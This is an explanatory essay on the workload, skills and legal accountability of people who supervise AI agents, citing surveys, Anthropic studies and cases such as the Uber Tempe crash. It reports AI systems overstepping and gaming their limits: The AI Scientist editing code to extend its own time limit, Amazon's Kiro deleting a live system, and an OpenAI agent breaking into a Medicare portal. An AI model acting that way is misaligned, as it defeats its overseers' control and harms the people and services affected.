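In a large American survey, workers whose AI tools needed close monitoring reported more mental effort and fatigue than other workers. The survey cannot show that monitoring caused the fatigue, but fieldwork in a laboratory and records from Anthropic suggest that it might because an agent can easily produce more than its supervisor has time to read. Supervisors' jobs also differ widely. Some people gain a say in what agents do and how, while others only get more output to check.

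### A survey of "AI brain fry"

In *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies, about four in ten of them leaders. They asked how people used AI, what their work was like, and how they thought and felt. They measured oversight by asking how much direct monitoring a person's AI tools required.

People whose tools required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort than people whose tools required little. They also reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. These percentages compare questionnaire scores. For example, if people with low-oversight tools averaged 3 on a five-point fatigue scale, a score 12% higher would be about 3.4.

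The researchers asked people whether they had ever had mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity, which the researchers call "AI brain fry". Of those who used AI at work, 14% said yes, with shares ranging from 6% in legal jobs to 26% in marketing. Many described a mental fog or a buzzing feeling. One senior engineering manager used one tool to weigh technical decisions and another to write drafts, and double-checked everything. The manager eventually realised that managing the tools took more effort than solving the problem.

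People who had experienced brain fry scored 39% higher on a measure of how often they made serious errors, and 11% higher for minor ones. If overload causes errors, an employer that gives a supervisor too many agents may be partly to blame for the supervisor's mistakes. But people reported their own errors, and someone who feels foggy may remember more errors without making more.

Workers who used AI to cut down on repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15% lower than those who did not, but their mental fatigue was no lower. Burnout questions are mostly about physical and emotional exhaustion, so a worker could be happier without the dull tasks and still find it mentally tiring to watch the software that does them.

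### Why the survey cannot show what caused the strain

The researchers surveyed each person only once, so they could not tell whether fatigue rose after someone began monitoring AI. People with demanding jobs may have both more AI to monitor and more other work to do. Bedard told Axios, in *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), that the team began the study partly because they saw the problem in people regarded as high performers. Those people may already have been overworked.

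Fatigue could also affect the oversight ratings, since tired people may find monitoring harder and so say that their tools need more of it. And because the same person rated both oversight and fatigue, a bad week could have raised both scores. This is more of a concern because workers who felt that their employer valued work-life balance had 28% lower fatigue scores, a bigger difference than the one for oversight. Good employers may prevent fatigue in ways unrelated to AI, or unhappy workers may give gloomier answers to every question.

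Another problem with the question about brain fry is that people had to judge for themselves whether AI had caused their fatigue. The researchers did put the question last so that it could not influence the earlier answers.

A better test would randomly choose which workers get an agent and measure fatigue before and after. The Taobao trial assigned its agent at random, so a short questionnaire for the workers could have provided this evidence.

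Bedard and colleagues recommend a limit on how many agents one person oversees, and write that productivity falls when a person oversees more than three at once. Their survey asked about AI tools, not agents, and people estimated their own productivity. A search assistant and an image generator would count as two tools, while ten agents inside one coding program might count as one. The result is a reason to be wary of using many tools at once, but it does not show how many agents a person can supervise.

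### What scientists could know, observe and control

The laboratory that Passi and Singh studied tests agents on biology tasks but does not rely on the agents for live work. Unlike most supervisors, its researchers write the tasks, know the subject and can take their time, but they still found some errors hard to see.

In one task, an agent had to work out from a video when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. It had to do the following:

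1. Take the position of the leg tip in every frame from tracking software.
2. Turn the positions into speeds and smooth them, because the raw speeds jump about.
3. Label the leg as swinging when its speed is above a cutoff, and as planted when it is below.
4. Use a second file to keep only the frames in which the fly was walking, since a leg also moves when a fly grooms itself.

The one-frame error that worried Ryo, the lead researcher, can arise when an agent moves data between the programming languages Python, which numbers items from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one. If the agent doesn't adjust for the difference, every label ends up on the wrong frame, but the code still runs without an error message.

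Ryo knew to look for the problem because he knew that the two languages number items differently, which someone with less experience might not know. He could see some errors on a graph of the leg's speed and the cutoff, but a shift of one frame is too small to stand out there. Even someone who knows about the numbering difference is unlikely to catch it without checking the frame numbers.

Ryo's team also had to decide how closely to control the agent. A short prompt gave it the goal and the data and left the method open. A long one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. In a small test, the agent did slightly better with the long prompt but was more expensive to run. Long prompts also require the scientist to foresee what could go wrong, and spelling out every step takes up much of the time that the agent was supposed to save.

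Agents do not always follow instructions or stay within limits. Passi and Singh cite tests of The AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI built to run experiments. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A supervisor who had set that limit would have had good reason to think the system was under control.

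### More output than anyone can read

Anthropic has studied its own employees, who use its product. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the agents employees worked with interactively were logging six hours for every hour people worked. The researchers combined usage records, calendars, surveys and other internal data with 17 interviews, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*.

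They also estimated how long it would take employees, at 250 words a minute, to read everything their agents wrote. The table uses the figures that Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, takes from the study. The last column shows how much of the output a person could read in ten hours a week.

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output | Share a person could read in ten hours |
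|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 83% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 38% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 23% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 2% |

A week has 168 hours, so no engineer could read all of this output. Much of it may not need reading, since software can test code automatically and agents write a lot of text before reaching an answer. But an engineer still has to decide which 2% to read, and even a careful engineer can miss an error in the rest.

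The agents do not make this choice easy. One engineer complained that they ask for help with a trivial problem as urgently as with a serious one, and compared them to a child who treats an unopened juice box as an emergency. Another employee, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person. This does not prove that the employees were overloaded, because someone who runs five agents and deals with one at a time will keep the others waiting. Hochstein points out that the study does not cover whether idle agents matter to the business.

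Some evidence suggests that quality did not suffer. Wallstreetcn reports that the researchers compared code written by agents with code the same employee wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Employees deleted or reversed about as much of each within 90 days. The comparison is useful because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of their own work. However, an error that nobody notices also survives for 90 days, and people may miss more errors in code they have not read.

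### Time spent managing agents

Anthropic's researchers use the term "meta-work" for tasks such as writing standing instructions for agents, building dashboards to monitor them and having one agent review another. Wallstreetcn reports that meta-work rose from about 10% of employees' interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The share was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29%.

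These figures are shares of sessions, not of working time. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), relying on a Guardian article, reports that employees spend 22% of their time managing agents. But if an employee spent half the week in sessions of equal length, 22% of sessions would be only 11% of the week. The figure could also leave out some supervision, because time spent checking an agent's work during an ordinary coding session may not count as meta-work.

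In an earlier Anthropic study covering February to August 2025, engineers increasingly described themselves as managers of AI agents. But in the records from that autumn, about nine in ten sessions were still about the work itself. The engineers may have meant that they now gave instructions instead of writing code, which is a change even if they spent little time organising their agents.

Bot Mutiny notes that outside researchers told the Guardian they doubted the motives behind the report and its framing, because Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market soon. A company that sells agents benefits from evidence that they make its staff more productive. It has less to gain from showing that people cannot keep up with the agents, so that finding may be more credible. But Anthropic's staff are unusually skilled and enthusiastic users of AI, and other workers may use far fewer agents.

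### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that constant requests for permission give users of its coding agent "approval fatigue", meaning they gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users can avoid the requests by confining the agent to a restricted environment, which takes effort to maintain, or by switching off all checks, which is usually unsafe.

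The 97% approval rate mentioned earlier fits this description but does not prove it. To measure approval fatigue, researchers could record how long reviewers look at each request. They could also test whether reviewers approve harmful requests more often late in the day.

Anthropic reports that its automated check did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. If that is right, users gained little control by approving each action themselves, but the log still recorded their consent to every one. According to The Decoder, Anthropic opposes rules that require a person to approve every action, arguing that they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic would benefit commercially if there were no such rules, though the experiments on checking give its argument some independent support.

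As users gain experience, they let more sessions run without approving each action, and they interrupt the agent more often. This may be a better way to supervise if people save their attention for moments when something looks wrong. But some of the extra interruptions may just replace refusals, because a person who no longer approves each action has to interrupt the agent to stop a bad one.

The change has other possible explanations. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Anthropic study behind these figures, says users may partly be changing a default setting to suit preferences they already had. People who stay for 750 sessions also probably differ from those who give up after ten.

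Agents are also working longer between checks. Pinkston (2026), in *Anthropic Study Reveals AI Agents Run 45 Minutes Autonomously as Trust Builds*, reports that the longest-running sessions grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. A supervisor who checks after 45 minutes can correct a bad plan, but is too late to prevent a harmful action the agent took in the tenth minute.

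### The skill to catch errors

Knowing the subject seems to help people rescue work that has gone wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts reached a verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%, with success verified by evidence such as code passing its tests. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of these sessions, and everyone else in 5% to 7%.

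Users with an intermediate grasp of the task at least partly succeeded in about 80% of sessions that ran into trouble, roughly the same as experts, compared with 60% for novices. Understanding the problem mattered more than being a programmer. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by knowing exactly which rules a program had to follow.

An AI model judged both expertise and success by reading the transcripts. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected the agent more than the agent corrected the user. People who happened to spot an error would therefore look more expert, which may exaggerate how much expertise helps.

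The same study found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. This division of decisions matters for blame because users who ask for the wrong thing made the mistake themselves, but if the agent chooses a bad way to do the right thing, the user may never have known there was a choice.

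Some workers worry that supervising agents will erode the knowledge they need to do it. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, which covers the company's earlier study, quotes an engineer who complained that when output is so fast, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something". Staff also took routine questions to Claude before asking a colleague, which reduced mentoring.

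The engineers may have gained other skills, because they took on more work outside their specialities. Anthropic reports that 27% of the work they did with Claude was work that nobody would otherwise have done. An engineer might therefore become worse at finding a subtle bug by hand but better at building a website. These are the engineers' own impressions, and testing them without an agent, before and after a year of supervising one, would be more convincing.

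Newcomers may have the bigger problem. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9%. Hochstein warns that if the software industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually run out of senior ones. Bainbridge raised the same concern about factories that relied on former manual operators.

### More discretion or just more checking

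Anthropic's employees can often change how their agents work. One team used to write short text for the company's website, such as the greetings on Claude's home page. When AI took over that work, the team began writing instructions and tests for the AI. People in such a job can fix a faulty instruction themselves, so they bear more responsibility. Hiring managers at Anthropic now put more emphasis on judgement and autonomy, and less on technical knowledge.

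Other workers get the agent's output but cannot change how the agent produces it. *Humans in the Loop* describes three problems that companies use generative AI to solve, and each could affect workers differently. If a company uses AI to clear a backlog of simple tasks, the worker may then have a backlog of outputs to check. If AI stands in for experts from other departments, the worker has to judge advice outside their own field. If AI helps a beginner work like someone with more experience, the beginner may not know enough to spot its mistakes.

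The study also found that employees often have considerable freedom in how they use generative AI. Professionals in offices seem more likely to have that freedom than call centre workers, whose employers choose the software and decide how many chats each worker takes.

More discretion does not necessarily mean less work. An Anthropic employee described "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. The median employee there spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, partly because the company has grown.

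There is little evidence on pay. *Humans in the Loop* contrasts nuclear operators with machine minders, but these examples come from older kinds of automation. The contrast suggests that supervising a machine does not earn high pay by itself, and that scarce skills and how serious an accident would be may matter more. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's report recommends that technology companies give workers shares. Shares would let workers benefit from higher output, but would not help much if they lost their jobs over an agent's error.

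Workers whose roles now include supervising agents may also find it harder to demand more money or leave if other employers are hiring less. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but less hiring. It also found that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising people's roles.

The extra work may not appear in the job description. UKTN's *Supervising AI agents could have ‘hidden challenges’ say researchers* reports that Lara Shemtob of Imperial College London and colleagues warned in the journal *Occupational Medicine* that employers must measure the demands of supervising AI and build them into people's roles, or hidden work could cancel out the benefit of automation. They also expect mistakes to become harder to detect as agents grow more autonomous, which would put more strain on their supervisors.

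This is a warning, not a measurement, but Anthropic's reading times show how large the hidden work could be. Hidden work could also affect who gets blamed. If an employer records how many cases a worker closes but not how long the worker spent checking the agent, a worker who had two minutes for a check that needed ten would have trouble proving it.

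## Who answered for real errors, and what the law says

When an error becomes public, investigators and courts sometimes work out what the person supervising the system could have done. In the best-documented case, the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test vehicle, both the supervisor and the company could have prevented the crash, but prosecutors charged only the supervisor. In two cases where no worker was visibly in charge of the AI, the company took the blame. The law usually makes employers pay for harm their staff cause, but leaves them fairly free to discipline those staff.

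The table compares five cases. In two of them, the reading list and the Air Canada chatbot, the AI only produced text, so it was not an agent in the sense used here.

| Case | What the supervisor could see | Time to act | Power to stop it | Would careful supervision have prevented the harm? | Who faced consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test vehicle, 2018 | The road and the pedestrian | 2 to 4 seconds | Yes | Probably | The operator got probation and lost the job; Uber settled with the family and had to stop testing in Arizona |
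| Amazon's Kiro agent, 2025 | Not public | Not public | Probably, by limiting its access beforehand | Probably, if a second person had reviewed the change | Amazon blamed "user error" but announced no sanction |
| *Chicago Sun-Times* reading list, 2025 | Every title | Until the deadline | Yes | Yes | The writer lost a client |
| Air Canada chatbot, ruling in 2024 | No known supervisor | None | None | Only if the airline had tested its answers | The airline paid |
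| Australian Medicare portal, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Unclear | Officials criticised OpenAI |

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving software was driving itself along a test route in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if something went wrong. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

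The crash investigation, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds:

1. About six seconds before the impact, Vasquez looked down towards the centre console.
2. At 5.6 seconds, the car's sensors detected Herzberg. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path.
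3. At 3.9 seconds, the car came out of a curve. Herzberg was now where a driver watching the road would normally look.
4. At 1.2 seconds, the software determined that a crash was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, so everything depended on Vasquez.
5. About one second before the impact, Vasquez looked up. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

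The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. Hard braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped the car in time. Nothing blocked the view, and the street lights were bright enough.

Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Her phone was streaming a television show the whole time. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging program on her work phone while the show played on another phone. She had told investigators she was using the car's tablet, but its records show she was not.

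Uber had also removed safeguards that might have saved Herzberg. Its test cars used to carry two operators, one to watch the road and one to take notes. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both tasks to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. It also switched off Volvo's automatic braking whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

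Uber filmed its operators, but managers rarely watched the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. After the crash, it went back to two operators in each car, kept Volvo's automatic braking on, and installed cameras that sound a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds.

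### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to deal with automation complacency as contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and nobody can use its accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons. Polk recommended asking an expert what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", which is the right question to ask about any supervisor.

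Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) also required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses. Uber had suspended her after the crash and laid her off in May 2018, when it closed its Tempe operation.

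Uber did not face a criminal charge, but it settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019). Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test self-driving cars.

### Could the operator have prevented it?

Vasquez could have prevented the crash, so she was not an accountability sponge as defined earlier. A careful person in her seat would probably have braked in time.

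However, this test assumes that the substitute is paying attention, and Uber had given its operators a job that made this hard. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times in all. The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The fact that 18 operators were caught with phones, despite so few checks, suggests that others struggled too.

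Still, starting a television show is different from letting one's mind wander. Vasquez may have had little chance to prevent the crash in the last second, but she had plenty of chances earlier. She was under no time pressure when she set off, and she could have left the phone in her bag. Her case resembles that of the supervisor who sleeps through an alert after a night of drinking.

Both the defendant and Uber could have prevented the crash, but Uber could have done so more reliably. In court, a defence lawyer described Uber's decision to leave her alone in the car as "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor said that she "had one job and one job only", which was not quite right, because Uber had also given her the second operator's job. But she had not needed to do anything on the tablet for the last 19 minutes before the crash, so the extra job does not explain why she was looking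 down.

The case only partly fits Elish's argument. Vasquez, the operator, was convicted of a crime and Uber was not, even though investigators faulted both. But there is no sign that blaming Vasquez protected Uber. Polk cleared the company before prosecutors charged her, and a company's guilt is often hard to prove in such cases anyway.

Some safety researchers would object to naming one person's failure as the main cause. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that accidents usually come from a combination of factors and can happen even when every part works as designed. They recommend assuming that the people involved acted in good faith and made the best judgements they could with the information they had. That assumption fits the pilots of Boeing's 737 MAX, whom nobody had told about important features of a new flight system, but it fits an operator who was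 streaming television much less well.

Their approach is better for preventing the next crash than for deciding what one person deserves. If Uber had replaced Vasquez and changed nothing else, the next operator would have sat alone in the same car, with the same braking system switched off.

### Amazon's "user error"

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Kiro determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment". A 13-hour outage followed.

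Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the outage affected one service, which customers use to track their costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. It added that the same thing could have happened with any other developer tool or a manual change. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error, but objects that an AI agent made this one.

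Both points are reasonable. The wrong permissions explain how Kiro could delete the system, but not why it chose such a drastic fix. A human engineer with the same permissions might have hesitated to delete it.

"User error" is also vague, because the user could be the engineer who started Kiro or a colleague who set up the access earlier. If the engineer knew that Kiro could delete a live system and let it run anyway, they had control and used it badly. If they relied on permissions that someone else had set wrongly, they may have had no reason to worry. Amazon did not say which happened, or whether Kiro showed anyone its plan first.

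Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes a senior AWS employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". If they were foreseeable, whoever decided how engineers could use Kiro had the best chance to prevent them. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that AWS had not required a second person to review the agents' changes. Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, a change no individual engineer could have made. Adding this safeguard isn't an admission of fault, but it suggests that Amazon thought the problem went beyond one person's mistake.

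The number of outages is in dispute. The Financial Times reported at least two, and Amazon says that the second never affected AWS.

Amazon gave a similar explanation a few weeks later. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the company's retail website had four serious incidents in one week. According to Amazon, only one involved an AI tool, and none involved code written by AI. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called this a user error too, but admitted that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have.

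The engineer may have had less control than "user error" implies. If they had checked the advice against the wiki, they might have found the same advice there. To catch the error, they would have needed to know that the page was out of date, and updating it may have been somebody else's job.

Amazon had a commercial reason to play down the role of AI, because it sells Kiro to other companies. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. The deletion may have corrected a mistake. Quinn (2026) wrote in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that the company's public statements had shifted from "informing" to "coping".

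Amazon both developed and deployed the agent, so blaming the user protects it in both roles. But it did not name the engineers or mention disciplining them, and blame without a sanction is a fairly mild form of what Elish describes. A more precise account of the error would be more useful. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures in specifying an agent's rules, in translating them into a form the agent can use, in the agent's compliance with them, and in inspecting what it did. The wrong permissions would fall under the first two, and the missing peer review under the last.

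### A reading list of invented books

On 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books. Ten of them did not exist, although the list attributed them to real authors. A freelance writer for King Features, a company that sells ready-made articles to newspapers, had used an AI chatbot to produce the list and had not checked it.

The writer clearly had effective control, because anyone could have found the errors in a few minutes by searching for the titles. He publicly accepted the blame, and King Features stopped working with him, saying he had broken its rules on AI.

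An editor at King Features or the *Sun-Times* could also have caught the errors by running the same searches. King Features sold the list without noticing them, and the *Sun-Times* printed it in a supplement that its newsroom had neither written nor approved. The newspaper apologised and removed the supplement from its digital edition, and the writer lost a source of income. He deserved blame, but he also took the largest share of it and was the easiest person to replace.

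### When no worker is in view

In November 2022 a man whose grandmother had just died asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not give these reductions after travel, and it refused to refund the difference. He took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

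In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided on 14 February 2024, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a passenger. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the idea. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why a passenger should check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

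No worker seems to have been watching the chat, so the airline had nobody nearby to blame and tried to blame the software instead.

In the Australian case, too, the company was the obvious party to blame. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) says the agent was doing a health research task at the time. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that nobody believed "at this stage" that it had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

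Much of the anger was about what happened after the breach. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that officials were furious that OpenAI took months to disclose it. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). A worker watching the agent might have been able to stop the break-in, depending on what they could see, but reporting it to a foreign government was the company's decision. The government's conduct also came under scrutiny. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra.

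These two cases suggest that a company is more exposed when there is no human between it and the error. Coverage of the Therac-25 radiation machine, in which the *New York Times* blamed the computer, also suggests this. But the two cases differ from Tempe in other ways too. Nobody died in either, and a prime minister complaining about a foreign company has little reason to look for a junior employee to blame.

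### When a worker can be sued, dismissed or prosecuted

In the United States, Britain and many other countries, an employer must usually pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of their work. This rule, called vicarious liability, applies even if the employer did nothing wrong, partly because the employer profits from the work and can insure against accidents.

An employer is vicariously liable only when an employee did something legally wrong, and an AI agent is not an employee. If the agent errs and every worker was careful, the employer is not vicariously liable. The injured person must then show that the company itself was careless, broke a contract or is liable on some other ground, as the passenger did in the Air Canada case. A company therefore cannot avoid paying merely by showing that the worker supervising the agent did nothing wrong.

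A worker can still be liable when the employer pays. Someone injured by a careless employee can generally sue the employee as well as the employer, but seldom does, because the employer has more money and usually insurance. The employer may also be able to recover its loss from the worker. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), Britain's highest court let an employer do this to a lorry driver who had reversed into his father. The decision was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to use it except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct.

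Other places protect workers by law. California generally requires employers to cover losses employees incur doing their jobs. German courts base the worker's share of the loss on how careless they were, from nothing for a slight slip to most or all of it for gross negligence. A supervisor who missed one wrong date among hundreds of proposals would probably owe little under the German rule.

Dismissal is a much more realistic threat. In most American states, an employer can dismiss a worker for almost any reason the law does not specifically forbid, without showing that the worker could have prevented the error. British employees who have been in the job long enough can challenge a dismissal, and a tribunal will ask whether the employer investigated properly and acted reasonably. A worker who had two minutes for a check that takes ten could raise that with the tribunal. Many American union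 contracts similarly require "just cause" for dismissal.

Criminal prosecution is rare and usually requires more than an ordinary mistake. In Arizona, for example, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. To be reckless, a person must be aware of the risk and consciously disregard it. Vasquez's case involved a death and a phone streaming television, and few office workers who supervise AI agents will face a comparable situation. They are far more likely to lose a bonus or a job, and the law offers the least guidance on whether those penalties are fair.

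### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act deals with supervision directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used to select job applicants, manage workers or assess a person's creditworthiness. An agent that refuses refunds to shoppers would not normally be high-risk. Software that detects financial fraud is exempt from the credit category, so these rules may not help the analysts who review fraud alerts.

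Article 14 is about how developers design the system. People must be able to oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
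- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use if the system presents a serious risk. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

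These duties cover most of what effective control requires. Article 14 covers knowledge and means, and Article 26 covers authority. Neither lists time separately, so an employer that gave a trained, fully authorised worker 300 decisions a day might argue that it had complied. A regulator could reply that a worker without time to check lacks the necessary support and cannot oversee effectively, but a rule that mentioned time would be easier to enforce.

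The duties fall on developers and deployers, and neither article makes the worker who oversees the system personally liable. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not prevent the company from disciplining the worker, though the worker could cite a missing stop button or lack of training in their defence.

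None of these duties applies yet. EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

It is also unclear how Article 14 will apply to agents. Besides objecting to reviews of every action, Baum and colleagues argue that checking general patterns catches gradual harms too late. They think setting an agent's rules and limits in advance arguably counts as oversight under Article 14. If regulators agree, the most important overseer in many companies will be whoever writes those rules, and the worker watching the screen will be there to catch errors the rules miss.

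Another EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A developer can be liable for injury or property damage caused by a defect. Its liability to the injured person is not reduced because someone else also made a mistake, so it could not owe less by blaming a supervisor who missed the error. That removes part of the shield that Elish describes, but the directive does not cover purely financial losses such as a wrongly refused refund.

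### Sorting agents like animals

A proposal from Harvard would classify AI agents the way medieval law classified animals. Both act on their own, cannot pay damages and belong to someone who benefits from them.

Under common-law rules with medieval origins, the keeper of a wild animal such as a bear had to pay for any harm it did, however carefully they had kept it. The keeper of a tame animal such as a dog had to pay only if they had been careless or already knew that dog was dangerous. Similar rules for AI agents could make a deployer pay for any harm done by an agent with wide powers over money or computer systems. The deployer of a limited agent with a good record would pay only if the deployer had been careless or had ignored a warning.

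This would help supervisors in one respect. The law of animals mainly holds the keeper liable, and a worker who watches an employer's agent is more like a stable hand than a keeper. If the deployer has to pay whether or not anyone was careless, it gains nothing in court by showing that the worker was, though it could still dismiss the worker afterwards.

The hard part would be deciding which agents count as tame. An animal's species is fixed, but an agent can gain new abilities with one software update or one change to its permissions. Kiro would look tame if it could access only a test system, but not if it could delete a live one.

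### Dividing responsibility in court

No court appears to have divided responsibility for an AI agent's error between the company that deployed it and the worker who reviewed its output. Vasquez pleaded guilty, so no jury decided how much of the fault was hers, and Uber settled with the family. In the Air Canada case, no worker reviewed the output.

The closest rulings concern lawyers who submitted court documents citing cases that a chatbot had invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge jointly fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. One of the two had signed the document without checking his colleague's research. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case but did not punish their firm, because it had taken reasonable steps to prevent such errors.

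The Alabama judge looked separately at what the organisation and the individuals could have done, as a court would have to do in a dispute about a supervised agent. But lawyers have a personal duty to check what they file, looking up a case takes minutes, and the lawyer in Alabama had used the chatbot against the firm's policy. A service worker would have a much better defence if their employer required them to use an agent and decided how long they had to check its work.

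### Why public incidents cannot give a rate

Five cases cannot show how often supervisors take the blame for errors they could not have prevented. More cases of the same kind would not help, because whether an error becomes public is related to who gets blamed for it.

Public cases could understate or overstate how often employers discipline supervisors for AI agents' errors, and nobody knows which is more likely. Suppose supervised agents make 1,000 serious errors and employers discipline the supervisor after 200 of them, or 20%. If reporters hear about two of those 200 and 18 of the other 800, discipline will appear in only 10% of the public cases. If dismissed workers are more likely to talk to the press, reporters might instead hear about ten from each group, and the figure would be 50%.

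Employers have little reason to publicise discipline, and workers who hope to find another job may not want to either. Uber's dismissal of nine operators for using their phones became public through an investigation after a fatal crash, and would probably have stayed private otherwise.

Errors that supervisors prevent are even harder to count. Uber's records list 37 crashes and other incidents involving its self-driving test cars in the 18 months before Herzberg died. In one, the operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the car's lane, and hit a parked car. The operator may well have prevented something worse, but the records count the incident as a crash, and would not include it if the operator had also missed the parked car.

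## Changes to the job that could improve supervision

Employers can redesign supervisors' jobs to give them a better chance of preventing the agent errors they answer for. Researchers have tested improved approval requests with AI agents and found that what a request shows matters more than how many requests there are. Most other proposals are based on experience in aviation and airport security. Some technology companies would let software replace people in routine reviews.

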